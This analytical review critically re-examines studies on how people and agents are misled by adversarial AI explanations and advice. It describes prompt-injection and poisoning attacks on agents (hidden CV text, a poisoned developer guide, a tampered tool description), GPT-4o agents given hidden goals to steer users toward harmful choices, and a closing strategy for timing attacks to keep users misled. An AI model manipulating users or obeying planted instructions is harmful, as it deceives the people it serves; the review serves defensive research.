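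After each question, participants rated their trust in the explanation from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating. The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = average of T(u, q, e_A) − average of T(u, q, e_B)

T is the trust rating that user u gives on question q, and both averages are over users. The adversarial explanation e_A uses combination s to support a wrong answer, and e_B is an ordinary explanation of the right answer. A gap of zero means users trust the two explanations equally on average, and a positive gap means they trust the adversarial one more.

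| Reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Trust or distrust of AI in general | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

*Fewer than 1% of ratings had another reason.*

Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations keep people trusting wrong answers. In their study, people who relied on the AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, while those who relied on what they already knew could tell the two apart.

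### What the near-equal ratings can prove

Average trust in right and wrong answers was close. The difference was 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.18, so even at the upper end, right answers would have an advantage of less than a fifth of a point. The difference was not statistically significant, but that alone would not prove that trust was equal, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

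It is less clear why the ratings were close, because participants gave their reason only after seeing the answer and its explanation. Someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to tick "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation", which moves their rating out of the first row. The ratings left in that row then come mostly from people who didn't recognise the error, which could partly explain the similarity.

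Across all ratings, average trust was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones. A regression estimates the difference at 0.37, which is highly significant. The paper reports a positive trust miscalibration gap, but under its own formula the overall gap is negative. Participants noticed some of the errors, but their trust fell by much less than an operator would hope.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of persuasive wording, which would require testing the same wrong answer with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one. According to the formula, the ordinary explanation has no special framing and supports the right answer, while the adversarial one has framing and supports a wrong answer, so two things change at once. In the description of the procedure, however, both kinds of explanation use the same template. If so, the gap measures only how well people distinguish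 right answers from wrong ones.

The ratings were also lukewarm, averaging 4.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They were lukewarm for right answers too, which could equally mean that the explanations failed to win trust for those answers. The survey recorded no decisions, so we don't know how many participants would have acted on a wrong answer they rated 4 or 5, and these figures are not an estimate of w.

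### Hard questions, persuasive fields and trusting users

The overall average conceals large differences between kinds of question.

| Questions | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium difficulty | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High difficulty | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
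| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

*The first three rows divide the questions by difficulty and the others by field. The right-answer figure for medium difficulty follows from the paper's regression.*

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. This is the study's best support for the idea that explanations matter most when people can't check the answer. It applies directly to the saver, who asks an agent about funds because she can't easily judge them herself. Business, the field closest to hers, was where trust in wrong answers most exceeded trust in right ones.

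Fan and colleagues suggest that users tend to trust wrong answers in business and medicine because explanations in those fields can sound factual and authoritative. That is plausible, but the wrong options may also have been easier to spot in some fields than in others. The mix of questions also differed between right and wrong answers. Mathematics, for example, accounted for 15% of the ratings of wrong answers and 9% of the ratings of right ones. The difficulty labels came from GPT-4o, not the participants.

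Citations with statistics earned more trust than a general rationale in nearly every field, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The more detailed ranking of combinations is less reliable. Equations appeared only in mathematics questions, yet combinations with equations hold five of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten. This pattern is typical of averages based on very few ratings, which are more likely to be very high or very low by chance.

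The youngest users (18 to 24) rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 points for people aged 25 to 64. The gap was 0.19 to 0.26 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.51 to 0.59 for graduates. The age and education differences may be largely the same effect, because the team recruited partly at a university and many of the youngest participants were probably students who hadn't finished a degree.

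The researchers also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but their figures don't support this well. Participants who strongly trusted AI initially rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 and in right answers at 5.78, the largest drop of any initial-trust group. People who only somewhat trusted AI trusted wrong answers more, at 4.80. The strongly trusting group also had only about five people, too few to draw a conclusion either way.

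### The same answers without an explanation

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a better test of what explanations do by including a group that saw none. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, and gave each eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. In every group, half of the AI's answers were right and half wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

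| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A case for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |

*25 people per group. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.*

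The second row is the closest to an adversarial explanation. A language model wrote a one-sided case for each answer, whether or not the answer was right. This raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, but most of the increase came from right answers. Acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and by 5 points for wrong ones, and the 5-point rise could easily be chance because there were only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group.

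Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", but in their results, people who saw a one-sided case made slightly more correct judgements than people who saw no explanation. The researchers also say that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. However, this share was highest (47.3%) in the group with no explanation and lowest (40.9%) in the group that saw arguments on both sides.

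Explanations seem to make people accept more recommendations, but an argument for a wrong answer may be slightly less convincing than an argument for a right one. The wrong answers here were the model's own mistakes, and nobody selected the explanations for persuasiveness. An adversary who tested many explanations and kept the most persuasive could make wrong answers as convincing as right ones.

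### True facts and harmful wording

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose a fund gained value in seven of the last ten years and lost value in the other three. An agent can lead with the gains or with the losses, and that may change whether a saver who dislikes large swings chooses the fund.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this problem rhetorical misalignment and define it by comparing three payoffs. R₀ is what a person can expect to gain by deciding without the AI, R* is what a perfectly rational person would gain from the AI's information, and R is what a real person gains after reading the AI's text. The information is worth R* − R₀ in principle, and they attribute the loss, R* − R, to the wording. This can overstate the effect of wording, since a tired or confused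 reader will also fall short of R* however the text is worded.

In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small model based on Llama.

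Some of these harmful switches are easy to explain, because the model's answer was wrong in 35% of the trials. But in 19 cases, roughly two thirds of all the harmful switches, the model was right and the participant still changed a right answer to a wrong one. In one example, a patient had earwax but reported good hearing. The analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, which led a participant to change an answer that had been right.

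The wording may well have caused that switch, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis, and people change some right answers whenever they get a second chance. The participants' own accounts offer further evidence, though it isn't conclusive. In 58.9% of the accounts the researchers could classify, people had deferred to the AI as an expert source.

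A second experiment held the facts constant. Different models worded the same set of medical claims, and the researchers compared a rational reader with one prone to common biases. The biased reader lost at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy with the five larger models and 3.0 to 6.4 points with the three small ones. However, both readers were language models, and the biased one was instructed to be swayed by framing, so neither this experiment nor the one with people isolates the effect of wording on human readers.

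Nobody in either experiment was trying to mislead. An adversary who chose the wording deliberately could presumably raise the rate of harmful switches above 2.81%, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much.

### What people stop checking when they delegate

In all of these experiments, participants were given an answer and asked to judge it. People who use an agent, by contrast, usually give it a job, turn to something else, and come back to a finished result.

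In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Several described a sensible trade-off, checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or the tool had done well before. One checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others noticed the lapse only after an obvious error, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

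The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident when they missed them. Most had reviewed the code, but they either ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem or found evidence of the defect and misread it.

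A manipulated recommendation closely resembles a silent defect, although this study had no adversary and code differs from financial advice. The agent names a fund, gives reasons and reports no error. The saver can confirm that the fund exists and that its fee matches the one on the page, but neither check can reveal that a better fund is missing from the list.

### HAT-Lab: manipulated agents at work

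In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attacks on agents to which people delegate tasks. They built a platform, HAT-Lab, where 303 participants completed realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Each participant took part in three of the nine scenarios.

Five scenarios attacked the agent's perception, meaning the material it reads. In one, hidden text in a job applicant's CV raised the applicant in the agent's ranking. Three scenarios attacked the agent's memory. In one of these, a poisoned developer guide led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. In another, the agent carried a user's health details from a medical appointment into a flight booking. The last scenario attacked the agent's actions, using a tampered tool description to make an AI travel agent add $10 to a competitor's fare so that the adversary's ride service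 looked like the better deal.

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI to do its work accurately, 75.9% said they often or always check its output, and about three quarters felt confident they could spot problems.

In the study's two best-known results, 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified one. After each scenario, the questionnaire asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving an attack. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe how it worked. About one in three of those who perceived an attack could do so.

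The second standard is very demanding. A recruiter who finds the ranking odd has no way of knowing that the CV contains invisible text, but can reject the ranking anyway. The first standard is loose, because someone could find a response odd for a reason unrelated to the attack. The share of people able to protect themselves could lie anywhere between the shares who meet each standard.

Both figures come only from the group with the weakest warning, a disclaimer at the start, rather than from all 303 participants. They also appear to be averages over tasks, because the rates reported for single scenarios in that group are about the same size. A person who faces three attacks has three chances to notice one, so the share of people who notice any attack can be higher than these averages. In another table, Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack,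 which is still a minority but much larger than the headline figure.

The study also doesn't report how often people acted on the manipulated output. Participants might have preferred a different applicant without noticing anything wrong, or followed the ranking despite feeling uneasy.

### Why expertise did not help

People with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly less than other users.

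| Warning | Domain professionals | General users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

*Share who reported something unusual or questionable.*

Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They think specialists focus on the quality of the output and assume the agent has worked honestly. In the scenario with the malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed anything, while 8.1% of general users did. But the overall differences are only three to four points, and the paper reports no test of whether they could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that expertise gave no visible protection, and that this applies to technical experts, since the study had few specialists from other fields.

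The pattern is stronger for formal education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, and people aged 35 or over noticed fewer than younger people did. In the study by Fan and colleagues, by contrast, older and better-educated people distinguished right answers from wrong ones more clearly in their trust ratings. The two studies may not conflict. Knowledge helps with an exam question because the reader can compare the answer with what she has learned, but it does not help her notice that a tool has added $10 to a fare unless she looks up the fare.

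From participants' comments, the HAT-Lab team derived six failure modes:

- In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for risks.
- Partial verification means checking the first few results and trusting the rest.
- Utility override means accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful.
- Algorithmic adherence is the assumption that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
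- Vigilance degradation is the gradual loss of caution after good experiences.
- Transparency preference means taking a security warning as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

The researchers believe that these modes reinforce one another. They think people check a useful agent less, trust it more because it keeps succeeding, and eventually stop judging its work at all. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues told similar stories. The researchers could not observe this progression in HAT-Lab because each participant used it for only about 40 minutes.

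The researchers treat low trust in the agent's output as a predictor of detecting attacks, but this explanation is less secure than some of the paper's others. Participants who reported low trust perceived 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those with higher trust. The researchers measured this trust after the task, however, so noticing an attack could have lowered it. In the same analysis, trust measured before the study made no significant difference to the share of attacks perceived (8.2% against 8.3%).

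The paper also describes a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated manipulation of the medical agent as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. However, in the published sample questionnaire, the severity question comes just after a sentence that reveals the manipulation, so a high rating does not establish that people had the danger in mind while they worked.

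### Which warnings helped

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static disclaimer appeared once, at the start, and only 24% of those who received it noticed it. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside every response. The interactive alert stopped the task when the agent's output was suspicious and required the user to acknowledge it. With the alert, 25.0% of participants noticed something unusual, and the share who correctly identified the attack rose from 2.7% to 17.2%.

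The alert worked far better when the user could check the output easily. The alert raised the perception rate from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task, where the attack planted an odd spelling in the letter, and from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task. The rate rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues conclude that an effective warning has to interrupt people and give them something they can easily verify. Of these tasks, the travel task most resembles the saver's choice of fund, because in both the user has to compare options using figures that the agent supplies.

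The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. No group worked without a warning, so the effect of the disclaimer is unknown. The paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. All the scenarios contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. An alert that makes people suspicious of everything would look successful here, although in normal use it would lead them to reject good advice. The alert also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output, and planted claims often look ordinary.

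Even with the alert, most people reported nothing unusual, and the warning may have harmed some of them. Participants who missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI more, and the increase tended to be larger with the reminder or the alert than with the disclaimer. One explained that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

The researchers also argue that users welcome interruptions, because people in the alert group found the experience pleasant. Within that group, however, the participants whom the alert had failed to help, those who perceived no attack, gave a higher average pleasantness rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who perceived one (3.96).

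## How far decisions worsen when people or agents follow manipulated advice

Noticing an attack doesn't guarantee a good choice, so measuring the damage requires scoring the final decision. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, scores the decisions of both people and delegated agents, which are AI systems that decide on a person's behalf.

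### People and delegated agents under the same manipulation

Both groups relied on a system that retrieves documents and bases its answers on them. In the manipulated version, Choi and colleagues poisoned the sources and gave the system standing instructions to reframe the evidence strategically. The decisions were synthetic and had known right answers, so the researchers could count errors exactly.

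| *The Illusion of Choice* | People | Delegated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| False-positive rate when judging whether the system was manipulated | 30% | 48% |

These are the largest falls, so typical ones were presumably smaller. Only 60% of the people who used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, even after a disclosure.

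The difference in how often people and agents correct their errors could matter more than the difference in how far their accuracy first falls. Suppose both start at 90% accuracy and suffer the full drop, leaving people wrong on 60% of questions and agents on 38%. If honest evidence then arrives and each group corrects its errors at the measured rate, people are still wrong on 36% of questions and agents on less than 3%, assuming nobody abandons a right answer.

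The agents' advantage also depends on the new evidence being honest. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of seven language models under pressure from users, points out that an agent must concede to some challenges to be correctable, but is easy to mislead if it concedes to all of them. Using an approach from signal detection theory, the study distinguishes between an agent's general tendency to concede and its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. We can't tell which of these explains a 93% correction rate unless we also know how often the agents gave up right answers.

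The same theory helps with the detection figures. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and zero means guessing. If we treat the 60% as a hit rate and the 30% as the matching false-alarm rate, people score 0.78, which is better than guessing but not by much. An agent that raises false alarms 48% of the time would have to catch about 77% of real manipulations to do equally well. False alarms are also costly when manipulation is rare. If one system in ten is manipulated, people with these rates will correctly flag 6 systems in every 100 and wrongly flag 27.

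The attack combined poisoned sources with hostile instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 50-point loss came from each. The figure may therefore not apply to an adversary who can only plant web pages. Separating the effects would require testing four versions of the system: one neutral, one with only poisoned sources, one with only hostile instructions, and one with both.

Some evidence suggests that reframing alone can change decisions. In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people read either original product reviews or summaries of them by chatbots that had not been told to slant anything. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the originals and 84% after reading the summaries. (The university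 describes this as "32% more likely", but it is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60%.) Choosing to buy a product isn't an error, so we can't convert the 32 points into lost accuracy.

People probably relied on the system more in the synthetic task than a saver would, since nobody has outside knowledge of an invented problem. The difference may be small for a saver asking about a fund she has never heard of.

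### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, changed the adviser's goal but not the evidence. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents, all built on GPT-4o. The neutral agent worked for the user's benefit. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as creating false urgency.

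Each participant worked through three scenarios with four options each, one good and three harmful. The financial scenarios involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one that was cheap up front but became expensive through a subscription. The emotional scenarios were about self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work, and the harmful options included withdrawing and blaming oneself. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers took the highest-rated option as the participant's choice.

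| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Financial: ended on the best option | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional: ended on the best option | 66% | 37% | 40% |

*The "best option" rows add together people who switched to it and people who kept it. Some of them rated another option equally high.*

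The paper's headline figures are the harmful shifts, but these include people who moved from one harmful option to another and so were wrong both before and after. The share who ended on the best option is closer to decision accuracy. It was about 33 points lower with the manipulative agents in the financial scenarios and 26 to 29 points lower in the emotional ones. (The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3% and 35.8% for the hidden-goal and neutral agents. The ones in the table come from the results section, where the four possible outcomes add up to 100%.)

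Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, perhaps because they see AI as objective about numbers.

 

A simpler explanation may be that the financial questions were harder. Even with the neutral agent, harmful shifts were 15 points more common in the financial scenarios than in the emotional ones. The hidden goal added a similar amount to both, 33 points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones.

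The manipulation tactics led to almost no additional harmful choices. They may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked when the agent used these tactics, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative agent, though that difference could be chance. Most people still called the manipulative agents helpful (79% and 87%, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent).

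The paper also reports that people with more trust in AI made more harmful financial decisions. The evidence is weak (P = 0.09), and the analysis tested more than two dozen factors, so a few would look promising by chance. The evidence for the main result is much stronger, although the choices were hypothetical and participants couldn't look up the unbranded products. Similarly, in an older experiment by Benton and colleagues, 56% of participants made the wrong decision with an aggressively manipulative model and 19% with a helpful one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

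### Agents that take advice from another model

A saver's agent may consult other agents, such as one run by a fund company. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models that took advice from another model. They had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security hole. Their adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and a hidden instruction either to help or to mislead.

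| Share of tasks solved | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online listings | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code changes | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| All tasks | 71% | 31% | 91% |

With a malicious adviser, the models scored slightly below the 25% expected from random picking on the listings. Being good at a task offered no clear protection, as the correlation between solving tasks alone and solving them under malicious advice was weak and not significant. Results for single models are rough because there were only 4 website tasks and 10 of each other kind. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to zero on the websites, for example, is based on only those four tasks.

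The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, they gave it −0.47 on average when the advice was malicious and +0.54 when it was helpful. The researchers think the models followed malicious advice because of naive trust rather than poor judgement. That fits the behaviour of the stock-picking agents that flagged false risk scores when asked and then used them anyway.

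To make use of this ability, the researchers built a "vigilance harness", software that keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. One query extracts the recommended action. Another estimates its value v without seeing the advice, and a third asks what the model would do alone. The harness then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is:

b = (1 + v)/2

P = bλ / [bλ + (1 − b)(1 − λ)]

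new λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

Here b is the likelihood that the adviser is helpful, P is the updated probability, and α (0.5 in the experiment) limits the size of each step. If the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the model's estimated success rate when working alone.

The harness raised the solve rate under malicious advice from 31% to 67%, but lowered it under helpful advice from 91% to 74%. This cut the gain from helpful advice from 20 points to less than 3, so the agent was close to ignoring its adviser. The abstract nevertheless describes this result as keeping the benefit of good advice.

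This happens because a single piece of advice moves λ from 0.5 to 0.5 + v|v|/4, which can't exceed 0.75. If τ is 0.7, the harness accepts the advice only when v is above about 0.9. With τ fixed at 0.5, the harness did much better on the listings (58% with malicious advice, 93% with helpful) and the code changes (55% and 100%), beating the unprotected agent in all four cases. That setting failed on the websites, where the harness solved 33% of tasks with a helpful adviser because the models gave even good steps a value near zero.

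A simpler remedy was to warn the agent that the advice might be manipulative. This raised the solve rate under malicious advice to 49% but lowered it under helpful advice to about 75%.

Whether an agent needs such protection depends on how many advisers are malicious. On these averages, an unprotected agent does better than one working alone if fewer than a third of its advisers are malicious. But the averages count every failure equally, even though installing a virus does more harm than missing a bargain.

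### Doctors and students given deliberately wrong advice

Professionals' knowledge only partly protects them from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary references if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

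Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the harm, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the physicians did equally well on the sound ones, their accuracy on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 62%, a loss of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who did was about 41 points.

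*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and a newer model. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating helps only if those models can recognise the error, and they might not if all three had read the same poisoned page.

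Medical students were much easier to mislead. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 students on 25 exam-style questions. Solan (2026) reports that accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct AI explanation and 9% with a misleading one.

Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy by 12 percentage points, from only 21% without explanations. In the misleading group, 70% of the errors were the specific option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Multiplied by the error rates, these shares mean that about 64% of all answers in the misleading group were the promoted option, against 20% without an explanation. The explanations therefore increased the share of answers matching the adversary's option by 44 percentage points, while accuracy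 fell by only 12. It is puzzling that correct explanations helped so little. The journal had released the paper before final editing, so the exact figures may change.

A study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* compared people with different levels of knowledge, using a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while primary care doctors had the harder job of listing possible skin diseases. DHInsights reports that a correct diagnosis with a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%. A wrong diagnosis lowered it by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. The explanation therefore accounts for roughly a third of the harm, which is cleaner evidence than the trust ratings in Fan and colleagues' survey.

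The doctors' accuracy did not drop when the AI was wrong. They had a different task from the lay people, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the doctors' task deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, which supports the explanation that experience made the difference.

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

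### Whether agents are easier to mislead than people

Choi and colleagues found larger losses for people than for agents, but research on shopping suggests the reverse. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, software that alters real web pages before an agent sees them. The researchers used it to add cues such as an expert endorsement or a claim of scarcity. MIT Media Lab reports that these cues shifted agents' choices even between otherwise identical products, and that agents were far more susceptible than people.

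The findings are compatible, because an agent can be easily swayed without making a worse choice. A buyer is no worse off if the agent picks the endorsed one of two identical products. An agent might use a cue to break a tie and still resist it when the evidence clearly favours another option. In the prize game described earlier, agents that always accepted the default did better than people. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), the published version of that research, also tested suggestions and highlighted information, and found that a nudge designed to help people improved some models' choices too.

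Agents also differ widely in how they respond to manipulated advice. With a malicious adviser, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 28 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 48. A comparison between people and one or two models could therefore show either group losing more, depending on which models the researchers picked.

### Why the losses differ so much

Some of the variation comes from what each study used as its comparison. In the accuracy formula, h is accuracy without advice, and c and w are the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice. If all the advice turns wrong, the loss is

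compared with no advice: wh

compared with right advice: wh + c(1 − h)

The loss from bad advice is larger when measured against good advice than against no advice, because it then includes the help that people would have received. The physician trial compared wrong advice with right advice, while Teng and colleagues included a group that received no explanation. Robinson and colleagues measured both, and the models' loss was 41 points against no adviser and 61 against a helpful one.

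The loss of accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. Solving the formula for w gives about 57% for Robinson's models (1 − 31/71) and about 57% for Teng's students (1 − 9/21). The two groups apparently followed wrong advice equally often, but the models lost 41 points of accuracy and the students lost 12, because the models could solve most of the tasks alone and the students could solve few. The match between the two percentages is partly luck, but it shows why a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that people resisted the advice.

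The physicians seem to have followed wrong advice less often. If they would have been right 75% to 90% of the time on their own, their 62% accuracy on the flawed cases implies a w of 18% to 31%, consistent with the 26% that Srinivasan and Thomason measured for doctors with high trust.

Knowledge probably helps most when people use it before they see the advice. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who did worst unaided deferred most, and people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. A saver who asks an agent which fund to buy, without a shortlist of her own, is in the weaker position in both respects.

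The studies also differed in how far the advice could be checked. The physicians had reference works, whereas the people advised by Sabour's agents had only the descriptions on the screen, and Robinson's models couldn't run the code they were judging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to advice as it becomes harder to verify.

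These experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of feedback. Sabour and colleagues revealed the best options only after the study, so participants couldn't learn from a bad choice and be warier of the next recommendation. That is fairly realistic for savings decisions. In shopping or travel, where people discover a bad recommendation within days, losses this large might not last beyond the first few decisions.

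## Attacks timed to users' trust, and whether trust recovers

People decide whether to follow an agent partly by how its earlier advice turned out, so an adversary can gain by choosing when to attack as well as what to alter. The best time to attack depends on the adversary's goal. A rival adviser who wants savers to abandon a good agent needs errors that savers notice, because these set off the loop that Fan and colleagues describe, in which conspicuous mistakes drive users away. A fund promoter who wants to keep misleading savers has to avoid that loop, and so needs errors that go unnoticed or at least reduce trust in the agent only slightly.

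The rival and the promoter should therefore target different questions. The rival should sabotage answers that savers can check for themselves, such as whether a well-known index fund holds American or Japanese shares. The promoter should give false answers only about unfamiliar funds, where a persuasive explanation can keep trust in a wrong answer about as high as in a right one.

### Driving users away from a good system

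*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on the rival's goal of reducing users' trust. In it, 225 people sorted 26 photographs of birds into nine categories. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the answer of an image classifier that was normally right 96% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The researchers attacked 5 of the first 16 photographs by adding noise that made the classifier name the wrong bird. They left the last 10 unaltered, and the classifier got all of them right.

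For some participants, the five attacks fell on random tasks. For the others, they fell on tasks where people were likely to be confident. To find those tasks, the researchers had asked 179 other people to identify birds unaided, and used agreement as a stand-in for confidence:

s = share of people who gave the most common answer

A second classifier, trained to predict from a photograph whether s would be high or low, was correct 87% of the time. An adversary could make the same prediction without knowing anything about the individual target.

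Attacks on the confident tasks did more damage. In the last 10 tasks, the final answers of participants who faced these attacks matched the classifier's significantly less often (p = 0.031). These participants also reported trusting it less, though that evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). Their decisions became less accurate as a result of relying on it less, because the classifier made no mistakes in those tasks.

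The likely reason is that the procedure never revealed the right answer. Participants could judge the classifier only by whether it agreed with them on birds they were sure of, and Lu and Yin had earlier found that people use such agreement to decide how much to trust a system.

The effect was small, however. Attack timing accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance between participants and 1.5% of the variation in trust, so the abstract's claim that timing "largely influences" both is hard to defend. There was also no significant difference in switching, the share of tasks on which participants adopted the classifier's answer after first giving a different one. Switching isolates the influence of the advice, so an effect of lost trust should appear there. The lack of a significant difference could mean that chance differences in participants' knowledge of birds produced some of the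 reliance result, or equally that switching is a noisier measure because it excludes tasks where the participant and classifier agreed from the start.

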